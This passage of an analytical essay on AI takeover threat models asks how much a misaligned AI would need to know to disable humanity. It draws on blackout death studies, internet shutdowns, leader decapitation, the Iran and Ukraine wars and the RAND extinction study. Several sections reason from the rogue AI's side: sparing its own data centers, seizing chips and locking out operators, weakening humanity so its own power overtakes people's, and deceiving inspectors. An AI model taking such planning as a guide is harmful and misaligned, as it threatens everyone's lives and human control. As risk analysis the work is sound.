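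NotPetya's damage to computing did not last very long either, because the software left most of the hardware intact. Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the shipping company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Physical attacks like those in the Gulf cause damage that takes longer to repair, but they reach fewer machines at a time.

### Sparing its own machines

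NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft. A government can survive that kind of mistake, but a misaligned AI that spread destructive software indiscriminately might disable the computers it was running on.

The AI would probably know where its own copies were running, so it could make a short list of machines to spare and attack everything else. That requires much less knowledge than finding every machine that people might use against it. But the attack would still harm people, because it would hit computers in hospitals, banks, water companies and power stations.

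An AI that disabled only a short list of computing sites could still put itself at risk. Cloud customers share buildings, and the AI's copies might be on some of the same servers as the systems it feared. The machines it wanted to keep would depend on networks, power and maintenance workers outside the data center. If people found out which sites it was sparing, they would know where to attack.

Seizing data centers might be better for the AI than destroying them, since it could use the chips itself while denying them to people. It would then need to lock out the people who run the sites and keep them from cutting the power or retaking the buildings. AI models broke into several real organizations' systems in 2026, but keeping control of a large data center against its owners is much harder.

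Chip factories pose the same choice over a longer period. An AI that wrecked them would stop people from replacing the chips they had lost, but its own chips would wear out too, so it would have to build or capture other factories within a few years. Alternatively, it could leave the existing factories running and keep the chips from people.

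## Can electricity and coordination be removed while people stay alive?

An attacker could disable much of people's compute and weapons production at once by cutting off their electricity. But far more people rely on electricity than on AI chips to stay alive.

Waterworks need electricity to treat and pump water, and sewage works need it to keep waste out of rivers. Hospitals have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries to keep running. Gas boilers, and the district heating systems that warm whole neighborhoods from one plant, need electric pumps to move the hot water. Food and insulin spoil without refrigeration. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes an apartment building in Kyiv where the heat, gas and water all go off when the power does.

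The same power stations supply barracks, arms factories, hospitals and homes through one connected network. An attacker can shrink the total supply but has little control over who loses power, because the government under attack decides how to ration what is left. Suppose, for illustration, that the armed forces and arms factories use 10 percent of a country's electricity and the government puts them first. The attacker would have to remove more than 90 percent of the supply before these users lost any power, and by then everyone else would have none. In practice governments also protect hospitals and waterworks, so homes and ordinary businesses lose power first.

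Armies can also do without the grid for longer than households can. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), a report by the Warsaw think tank OSW, notes that Ukraine's armed forces, like its farms and railways, run their machinery mainly on diesel. Arms factories are more vulnerable to outages, but many can run on generators at a higher cost.

### How many people die when the power fails

Death certificates rarely mention a power cut. Someone whose oxygen machine stops may die of lung disease, and a doctor will record it that way. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of actual deaths minus the number they would have expected in the same period without the power cut.

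The 2025 Iberian blackout is the simplest case to interpret because no war or storm caused it. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on April 28. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that 167 more people than expected died in Spain over the next two days, with a range of 28 to 300. The increase was largest among women aged 85 and over. Only eight deaths had been reported in the two countries. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no increase in Portugal and are unsure why.

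In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid and left millions of people without heat. The state health department eventually counted 246 deaths, including 161 from hypothermia, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Another 25 people died because the storm made an existing illness worse, for example by interrupting dialysis, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning. The count also includes 22 deaths on icy roads, which were unrelated to the power failure.

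The state's method probably missed many deaths. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that BuzzFeed News, which estimated excess deaths instead, put the toll at four or five times the 151 deaths that Texas then acknowledged. That would be about 600 to 750 people.

Researchers have compared nursing homes that lost power in a storm with homes that kept it, to separate the effect of the outage from that of the storm. Of 1,174 Texas homes in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, 231 reported losing power or water. Their residents' death rate was 0.13 percentage points higher (range 0.03 to 0.23). Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, followed 54,095 Florida nursing home residents after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Residents whose homes lost power were more likely to die within a week and within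 a month.

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid on September 20, 2017, and restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back. Dialysis centers appear to have run short of generator fuel and clean water.

Puerto Rico's official death count from Hurricane Maria stood at 64 for months. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Their range was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households reported only 38 deaths. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, so the true number may be higher. By the end of December, the average household had gone 84 days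 without electricity. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, commissioned by Puerto Rico's government, used death registrations instead. The researchers projected how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for the roughly 8 percent of the population that had left the island. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290. This estimate is probably better than the survey's because it draws on every registered death, and it falls well inside the survey's range.

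Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier. This raw count understates the effect because fewer people were still on the island. Their breakdown by cause is more useful, showing that deaths from sepsis, diabetes, heart disease and Alzheimer's disease rose while deaths from cancer did not.

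| Outage | Time without power | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 3 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 to 750 | 8 to 26 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days on average | 2,975 to 4,645 | 890 to 1,400 |

The death rate increases steeply with the length of the outage, but the table overstates how much of that increase is due to the loss of electricity. The hurricane also blocked roads, flooded homes and cut off water and telephones, and the Texas figures include people who would have died in the cold anyway.

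### Iraq after 1991

The American-led coalition that bombed Iraq in January and February 1991 deliberately attacked the country's power system. By the end of the war, Iraq was producing only a few percent of its prewar electricity output. According to the US Air Force's official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners had wanted damage that Iraqis could repair fairly soon and had tried to steer crews away from the equipment that takes longest to replace, but some units hit it anyway.

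Without electricity, Iraq's water and sewage systems largely stopped working. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated in 1993 that about 111,000 Iraqis had died in 1991 from the war's effects on health, roughly twice her estimate for soldiers killed in the fighting. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* gives her range for military deaths as 49,000 to 63,000 and notes that estimates for this war vary widely.

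The figures for children are the most disputed. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) trace their history in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. Late in 1991, the International Study Team surveyed households across Iraq and estimated that the death rate for children under five had risen from 43 per 1,000 births in the previous five years to 128 in the first eight months of 1991. That implied 46,900 extra deaths. But many families could not date the deaths they reported, and the rise was greatest in the Kurdish north, where the government had been crushing an uprising.

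Unicef ran a much larger survey with the Iraqi government in 1999. Its results suggested that child mortality in the center and south had more than doubled and stayed high. Unicef's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued. Among other researchers' estimates for most of the decade, the lowest was no more than 68,000 and the highest was between 380,000 and 480,000, according to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*.

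After Saddam Hussein fell, three more surveys asked tens of thousands of Iraqi women about their children. All three put the child death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000 and showed only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government, which had supplied the 1999 survey's field staff in the center and south, rigged that survey to get the sanctions on Iraq lifted.

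GICJ, an advocacy group that has long campaigned on Iraq, rejects this in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime* and says families were holding children's funerals almost daily. Dyson and Cetorelli have the stronger case, since all three later surveys agree. But those surveys relied on what mothers remembered years later. The staff of the 2004 survey thought so many deaths were missing that they interviewed every household again, and the numbers were still low.

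Nobody can say how many of the deaths in Iraq in 1991 were due to the loss of electricity, because war, uprisings, mass flight and sanctions all happened at the same time. This makes it hard for an attacker who wants to spare people to know whether it has done so. The coalition could photograph the power stations it had hit, but more than 25 years later researchers were still arguing about whether tens of thousands of children had died in the aftermath.

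### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system nearly 6,000 times since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, by the Ukrainian energy ministry's count. Ukraine had over 40 gigawatts of generating capacity before the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s attacks push Ukraine’s energy system to the brink*. In January 2026 attacks cut generation to 11 gigawatts, the Health Cluster (2026), a group of aid organizations, reported. (Capacity is what a system could produce at most, so the real fall in output was smaller than these two figures suggest. Some of the lost capacity is also in territory that Russia occupies.)

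That winter was Ukraine's coldest since 2010. At times people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). On several occasions, outages lasting several days left around 6,000 of Kyiv's roughly 11,000 apartment buildings, home to about two million people, without heat. Temperatures in many homes fell to 12°C.

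Russian attacks over the winter damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, more than half of what had been available in the autumn. The grid kept working, however, and OSW judged that Russia had "once again" failed to paralyze it. Imports from neighboring countries covered about 20 percent of consumption during the winter months. Ukrainians also bought much more fuel, apparently to run generators. Crews could usually repair drone damage within hours. By mid-March, households had some days with no restrictions on electricity.

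Ukraine's army also kept fighting. By November 2026, hourly power cuts had returned to most regions after more than 1,000 new strikes since September. That month, President Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian attacks had disabled more than half of Russia's oil refining capacity. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI told ABC News that Russia's goal is cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization, so Russia may not expect these strikes to disarm Ukraine. If it does, the results after four years are poor.

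It is much less clear how many people the outages have killed. Kyiv's city government told reporters in March 2026 that it had no record of anyone dying from the winter's power and heating cuts. Michele Heisler, medical director of Physicians for Human Rights, explains in the Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026) that cold raises blood pressure and makes blood more likely to clot. People then die of heart attacks and strokes, often days later, and doctors record those as the cause.

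A count of zero deaths is hard to believe when a ten-hour outage in mild weather probably killed more than a hundred people in Spain. Ukrainian hospitals admitted 1,469 people with frostbite or hypothermia in January, according to the BEARR Trust's *Nearly 1,500 hospitalised with frostbite and hypothermia in January* (2026), though some of them will have been soldiers or homeless people. Four people died of carbon monoxide poisoning in one weekend in February, according to ZMINA's *Deadly cost of Russian shelligs and blackouts* (2026). Carbon monoxide is a common cause of death in blackouts because people burn fuel indoors to keep warm.

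Marvi, Sikder and colleagues (2025), in *Winter's Toll*, surveyed 2,311 households about the first winter of attacks, in 2022–23. Almost 4 percent reported cold injuries, as did 10 percent of older adults. But the survey measured injuries and illness, not deaths. It also ran online and included only adults up to age 72, so it probably missed many of the people most at risk.

### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

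Witnesses before the US Congress have repeatedly warned that a long national blackout would kill up to 90 percent of Americans. Their main concern was an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the country. Pry (2014), in *Electromagnetic Pulse*, testified that such an attack, or a severe solar storm, could kill nine in ten Americans "through starvation, disease, and societal collapse." James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave senators two estimates of the share of the population that would die within about a year, two-thirds and 90 percent, according to Power Magazine. In 2017 two former leaders of a congressional commission on the threat repeated the 90 percent figure in a statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress warned North Korean EMP attack would kill ‘90% of all Americans’* (2017).

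The 90 percent figure has a weak basis. At a House hearing in 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a novel he had read before publication, *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after an attack. He asked William Graham, the commission's chairman, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was in the correct range, reasoning that the country could support perhaps 30 million people as a basically rural economy. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* reproduces part of the exchange.

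Another member of the commission, Lowell Wood, gave the commission's estimate of deaths in a blackout of more than a year as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more." He compared the result to life in the 1880s, and the 1880 census counted about 50 million Americans. That makes Graham's 30 million less absurd than its connection to a novel suggests. But Graham estimated how many people the land could feed without modern technology, and his argument doesn't show that a blackout would remove that technology. Tractors run on diesel, and other countries could send food, fuel and generators.

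Critics also doubt that a pulse could black out the whole country for a year. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds, concluded that a single high-altitude explosion could cause a blackout across several states but probably not a nationwide one lasting months. A reply in OTH Journal (2019) objected that EPRI had assumed only one weapon and had modeled part of the pulse at about 41 percent of the strength that Soviet tests suggest it could reach. Both objections are reasonable, and the severity of such an attack is still in dispute. But the dispute is about how long the power would be off, not how many people would die if it were.

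Puerto Rico's blackout is the best available evidence on deaths from a long outage, and its death rate was about a thousandth of what the witnesses predicted. If an American blackout killed people at Puerto Rico's rate for a year instead of 84 days, about 1.3 million Americans, or 0.4 percent, would die. That would be a catastrophe, but 90 percent would die only if the death rate rose enormously after the first few months.

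Ships and aircraft brought Puerto Rico food, fuel and equipment from the mainland, and Ukraine can import electricity from its neighbors. A blackout across the whole United States would leave far more people in need and far fewer nearby to help. Once towns ran out of clean water and food, deaths could rise much faster than in any outage that researchers have studied. Tens of millions of deaths are conceivable if nobody restored the power for a year. The 90 percent figure also assumes that almost nobody adapts or gets help, which no evidence supports.

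### A borderline means of attack

Whether a power cut counts as indiscriminate depends largely on how long it lasts. On May 2, 1999, during its war against Yugoslavia, NATO blacked out about 70 percent of Serbia with munitions that short-circuited the power system instead of destroying power stations. Engineers restored most of the supply within a day or so. This was fairly close to selective disabling, although even a few hours without power can kill people, as Spain's blackout did. Later that month NATO switched to ordinary bombs, which did more lasting damage and left much of Belgrade short of water.

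A blackout lasting weeks is indiscriminate, and an attacker who waits for it to weaken an army will first kill many people who were never going to fight. Of the 161 Texans who died of hypothermia, 125 were 60 or older. Soldiers are mostly young and healthy, and they have generators and fuel.

Unlike a pathogen, an infrastructure collapse doesn't spread from person to person. The people affected can end it by repairing the system, unless the attacker keeps hitting it. Russia has needed thousands of attacks just to keep Ukraine short of power. An attacker who didn't care whom it killed wouldn't need to find out who depends on what, but would still need a great deal of force for as long as people kept making repairs.

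### Turning off the internet

Coordination is harder to target than electricity because it is a relation among people and has no physical location, whereas anyone can find power stations on a map. An attacker can try to cut people's communication channels or kill their leaders.

Governments often cut communication channels themselves. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Officials usually say they want to stop rumors, exam cheating or unrest. Shutdowns are a useful test because a government that orders one knows its own country's networks and can instruct the companies that run them.

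The evidence that shutdowns prevent people from organizing is weak. On January 28, 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all internet and mobile phone service during mass protests. Navid Hassanpour (2014), in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, found that the protests then spread to more places in Cairo. He argues that people who could no longer follow events at home went out to find out what was happening, and that they organized locally instead of waiting for news from the main square. President Mubarak resigned two weeks later. But organizers had already called for large protests that day, so the shutdown may have contributed less to their spread than the timing suggests.

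Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) examines protests in India, where state governments order internet shutdowns very often. Violence tended to increase over successive days of protest under a shutdown, while the effect on peaceful demonstrations was ambiguous. Rydzak suggests that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, so people who can't communicate switch to violence. Officials may also order shutdowns when they expect violence, which could produce the same pattern, and no study of this kind can fully rule that out.

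A shutdown seems to work better when the government is also using force. Anita Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that Syrian government forces killed significantly more people during nationwide internet outages, and argued that the government timed the outages to support its offensives. In November 2019 Iran cut off nearly all internet access for about a week while its security forces put down protests over fuel prices. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths. The protests ended, but nobody can separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the shooting.

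Cutting off people's communications also deprives an attacker of information. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015) found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* that insurgents in Iraq carried out fewer attacks where mobile coverage expanded, perhaps because residents could report them safely. But Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) found in *Technology and Collective Action* that coverage in Africa was associated with more political violence. Phones may help whichever side gains more from what civilians know. An attacker who reads people's messages to learn who is organizing would lose that source by shutting the network down.

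Communications shutdowns harm everyone who uses the network, much as power cuts do. After India cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, residents took trains to the town of Banihal to get online, and full-speed mobile internet did not return for 18 months. Businesses lost income, and doctors lost contact with patients and colleagues. Few researchers have tried to count deaths from shutdowns alone. Shutdowns are probably much less deadly than blackouts of the same length, since water pumps and heating keep working.

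### Killing leaders

Research on killing or capturing leaders, which strategists call decapitation, has produced conflicting results. The three best-known studies all cover insurgent or terrorist groups.

Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) examines 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which attempts succeed. After a successful attempt, governments were more likely to defeat the insurgency, the war was more likely to end soon, and insurgent attacks were more likely to fall.

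Bryan Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that groups that lost a leader were more likely to end. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that did not. The effect halved by the group's tenth year and had nearly disappeared after about twenty years.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examines 298 cases of leaders killed or captured between 1945 and 2004. Groups that lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that did not. Religious, older and larger groups were especially likely to survive the loss of a leader. In a later article, Jordan attributes this resilience to bureaucracy, which lets a group replace people smoothly, and to popular support, which brings in recruits and money.

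Their methods explain part of the disagreement. Jordan compared groups that lost leaders with groups that did not, but governments tend to target the leaders of strong groups, which would survive longer anyway. Johnston reduced this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, though a government able to find and kill a leader may also be better at fighting the group in other ways. Price and Jordan also disagree about religious groups, which Price found easier to destroy than nationalist ones.

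Price and Jordan do agree that old, established organizations usually survive. This finding matters most for a whole society, because armies, ministries and police forces are generally much older than twenty years and have rules about who takes over when someone dies.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders since 1875. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Killing one person can therefore change a state's direction, but it seldom stops the state from functioning.

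### The death of Iran's Supreme Leader

The American and Israeli campaign of 2026 began with a severe test of whether killing a country's leaders can remove its coordination. On February 28, a strike killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who had held power for nearly four decades, at his compound in Tehran. The campaign's opening attacks also killed many other senior officials. Vatanka (2026) writes in *After Khamenei* that Khamenei had shaped every major decision on war, repression and the economy.

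Iran kept fighting after the strike that killed Khamenei, and its drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf before the next sunrise. The Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader, confirmed his son Mojtaba as successor about a week later, according to *Iran, Mojtaba and the future of the Islamic Republic* (Vatanka, 2026). Mojtaba had been injured in the same strike and was still out of public view when his father was buried in July, DW (2026) reported.

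In the son's absence, a group of senior officials effectively ran the country. *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes decision-making as increasingly decentralized, with the Revolutionary Guard now decisive and moderates sidelined. The state could still make and carry out large decisions, including the ceasefire of April 7. By July, officials and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the new leadership was younger, bolder and in better control of the state, although the economy and industry were weaker. The state was reportedly executing domestic critics.

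Iran's government had an obvious interest in looking unshaken. *System over leader* (Turani, 2026) describes how state media quickly presented the system as larger than any one man. Such claims are propaganda in any country, but the system's survival through months of war, a succession and a ceasefire supports this one. Its survival also fits what Price and Jordan would predict, since the Islamic Republic is 47 years old and had handled one succession before.

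One case can't settle the question. Iran might have fought better if Khamenei had lived, and a state with no institution ready to name a successor might have collapsed. Killing him also did not produce a leadership more willing to give in. An attacker who wants a country to stop resisting needs somebody there who can order it to stop, and a strike on the leaders can kill the only people able to do so.

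The attackers evidently had excellent information about where Khamenei would be that morning, but they could not learn from it who would be making the decisions a week later.

### What an attacker would need to know

To cut off electricity without causing many deaths, an attacker would have to know who would die without it and how soon. Maps don't show much of this information. In Kishore and colleagues' survey, 9.5 percent of Puerto Rican households reported problems with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and 14.4 percent had been unable to get medicines. Even Puerto Rico's government knew so little about who was dying that its official count was about 2 percent of the later estimate, and an outside attacker would usually know less.

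A grid's operators know it best. Ukraine's operators publish outage schedules that keep power flowing to essential facilities and share the shortage among everyone else. An attacker who took control of the grid instead of destroying it could use the same knowledge, and could restore power if people started dying, but would need the operators' cooperation or enough understanding to do their work. Even then, the attacker could not easily cut off the power of an army that had its own generators without also cutting off the fuel that hospitals and ambulances use.

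To disable coordination without mass killing, an attacker has to know people's informal ties. In a simple model from network theory, each person has k contacts on average, spread at random. If an attacker removes people at random, a large group of survivors can still pass messages to one another until the fraction removed reaches 1 − 1/k. That is 90 percent of the population with ten contacts each, and 99 percent with a hundred. In this model, an attacker who didn't know who talks to whom would have to kill nearly everybody to break up the network.

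Knowing who the best-connected people are makes the task much smaller. *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási, 2000) showed that networks in which a few members hold very many of the links survive random losses well but fall apart quickly when they lose those few. The model is crude, because real friendships cluster in families and towns, which makes a network easier to split, and people make new contacts when they lose old ones. Being able to pass on a message also doesn't mean that people will agree about what to do.

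Israel's attack on the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2024 shows how much preparation it can take to disrupt an organization's coordination. After years of intelligence work, Israel set off explosives hidden in thousands of pagers and radios that Hezbollah had bought for its members, then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and most of its senior commanders within weeks. Two months later, Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza it had been demanding. This was probably the most thorough recent attack of its kind, but it didn't destroy Hezbollah. It also wasn't very selective. The devices injured thousands of people, including children, and Lebanon's health ministry counted more than 3,700 deaths in the wider war.

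People also use the same networks to keep one another alive. After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rican households went an average of 41 days without mobile phone coverage, and 8.8 percent of those in the most remote areas said they had been unable to reach emergency services by telephone.

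## How much must an attacker know to kill indiscriminately?

An attacker who wants to kill a whole town with a disease doesn't need to know where the town's rifles are. But the disease has to work, and it has to reach even a shepherd who has been in the hills for a month. Either requirement can be harder to meet than finding the rifles.

How much an attacker must know depends mainly on the aim, which might be to kill a great many people, to kill enough that the rest can no longer organize resistance, or to kill everyone. These aims differ greatly in scale. Killing 8.3 million people would be one of the worst atrocities in history, yet 99.9 percent of humanity would survive. Even an attack that killed 99.9 percent of humanity would leave about 8.3 million survivors, roughly the population of New York City.

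### Killing a great many people

Mass death requires no knowledge of the victims. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which was not directed at anyone, killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). The same review cites an estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Most of the victims would starve because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Other modelers expect much less smoke and a less severe famine.

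No war has come close to those numbers. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds that years in which war killed more than about 0.1 percent of humanity are far rarer than the pattern of smaller wars would suggest. It therefore estimates that the yearly chance of a war causing extinction is almost zero. But nobody in those wars was trying to kill as many people as possible everywhere, so they are weak evidence of what a deliberate attempt would do.

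Most people who might want to kill millions lack the means. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The best-known private attempt at mass killing was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Aum had laboratories, recruits with science degrees, and assets commonly put in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In 1994 and 1995 it released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and on the Tokyo subway, killing 22 people and injuring thousands. Its attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody, as far as anyone knows.

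Aum could easily find victims on rush-hour subway trains, but its weapons killed far fewer people than it intended. This is only one case, and a cult hiding from the police in the 1990s had much less time and skill than a government weapons program. AI could supply some of the expertise that such a group lacks. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

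An indiscriminate attacker therefore needs to know a lot, but mostly about the weapon. Unlike a target list, this knowledge applies everywhere, so an attacker who can kill people in one city can probably kill them in another. It also lasts longer, because a weapon that worked last month will usually work this month, while a missile launcher on a target list may have moved.

### Killing enough people to end resistance

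It is much less clear how many people an attacker would have to kill to end organized resistance. The Dutch organization Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the number could be tiny. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered.

The example leaves out a lot. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and its commanders threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch government had left for London but had given its commander in chief the authority to surrender. Most people could also expect to survive the surrender.

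In other cases many more people died and the survivors fought on. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, and Britain did not surrender. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, but England and France fought a major battle at Poitiers in 1356. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed about 90 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas. The Aztec and Inca empires fell in the same period, but the Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence until the 1880s.

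The share of people who die before resistance ends has ranged from about a hundredth of 1 percent to about 90 percent or more. To predict where a particular society falls in this range, an attacker would have to know why its people are fighting, what they expect to happen if they stop, and who could tell them to stop. This is the situational understanding that indiscriminate killing was supposed to make unnecessary. An attacker who lacks it can kill more people to compensate, but the civil wars Kalyvas studied suggest that this can backfire.

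An AI might not need to end resistance immediately. The essay *Extinction Attacks* describes an attack that weakens humanity but leaves it stronger than the AI. The AI still wins if its power grows faster than humanity recovers.

Suppose humanity's strength is 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, while the AI's is 10 and grows by 20 percent a year. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to measure such strength. The AI would overtake humanity in about 15 years without attacking anyone. If an attack cut humanity's strength to 20 and left the AI's unchanged, the AI would overtake humanity in about four and a half years. The AI would not have to hit any particular target, as long as it avoided hurting itself.

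### Killing everyone

Extinction is much harder to achieve because even an extremely deadly attack leaves many survivors. The table shows how many of the world's 8.3 billion people would remain.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million |
| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |

Each additional nine in the percentage killed divides the number of survivors by ten. In Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote the earlier report on countering a rogue AI, says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill about 99.99996 percent of humanity to leave only 3,000 people. The survivors would need to find one another, feed themselves and have children, so a few thousand people scattered over several continents might still die out.

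The table treats everyone as equally likely to survive, but survivors would tend to be in places the attack did not reach. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships' passengers from landing, and influenza killed nobody there. Neighboring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, lost about a fifth of its people. A deadlier virus would not have helped an attacker against American Samoa, because the people there were never exposed to it.

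To kill people who have isolated themselves, an attacker has to find them. Some well-known fictional scenarios include this step. *Extinction Attacks* describes one, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a biological weapon kills almost everyone and drones then kill the survivors. Those drones would face the same problem as the aircraft hunting Iran's launchers, but their targets would be smaller and more numerous and would not have to come out and fire. The attacker would also need to find practically all of them. An extinction attack therefore at first needs less knowledge of its targets than selective disabling does, but needs more by the end.

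The Australian government tried something similar on wild rabbits in 1950, when its scientists released the virus that causes myxomatosis to control them. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected, and no one treated or quarantined the rabbits or tried to stop the scientists. Within about two years the population had fallen from about 600 million, by the usual estimate, to perhaps 100 million, a drop of about 83 percent. The decline was smaller than the disease's lethality partly because many rabbits never caught it.

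Then both the virus and the rabbits evolved. Milder strains became the most common within a few years, because an infected rabbit that lived longer had more time to pass the virus on. More resistant rabbits left more offspring. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that a standard strain killed about 90 percent of the rabbits from one district at first but only about a quarter after seven epidemics. By around 1990 Australia again had some 200 to 300 million rabbits.

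Rabbits are a poor model for people in some ways. They can breed several times a year, so they evolve resistance much faster than people would. People can also understand what is killing them and avoid it. And diseases don't always become milder, since some strains of the rabbit virus from the 1990s were again extremely lethal to rabbits without resistance. But the case shows that an attacker can't infer the number of deaths from how deadly a disease is to those who catch it. An attacker's knowledge of a disease can also go out of date once the disease starts to spread.

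### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most detailed public study of whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate warming of the planet as possible means.

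The researchers judged nuclear war the least plausible scenario. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. According to ABC News, the researchers also thought that current safeguards would stop an AI from triggering the use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions.

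RAND's researchers could not determine how likely pathogens were to cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility." They thought that a pandemic could in principle threaten the species, but that an AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also warned that a small surviving population would be less able to withstand the next disaster.

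The scenario of warming the planet with industrial gases came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Some of these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tons of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Changing the climate of the whole planet is the best case for the claim that killing everyone takes little knowledge of the targets. The attacker would not have to find anybody, because there would be nowhere to hide. But it would have to run a large chemical industry and conceal both the gases and their effects from governments that measure the atmosphere. The researchers were also unsure how AI would be instrumental in this.

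The researchers concluded that in all three scenarios an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without human maintainers. They thought it would fail if it lacked any one of these. Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging but thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

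Two of these four requirements concern people more than weapons. An AI that had to deceive thousands of workers and inspectors for years would need to understand them very well. Even an attacker who intends to kill indiscriminately may need to know who is monitoring it.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligent AI might use some means that RAND did not consider. This is hard to refute, but it applies equally to any list of scenarios, so it is also hard to use. Its stronger objection is that an AI would first take control, which requires far fewer deaths, and could then kill everyone "by any means and over any timespan." If nobody could resist any longer, the AI could search for isolated communities as slowly as it liked, so it could start without much of the knowledge it would otherwise need.

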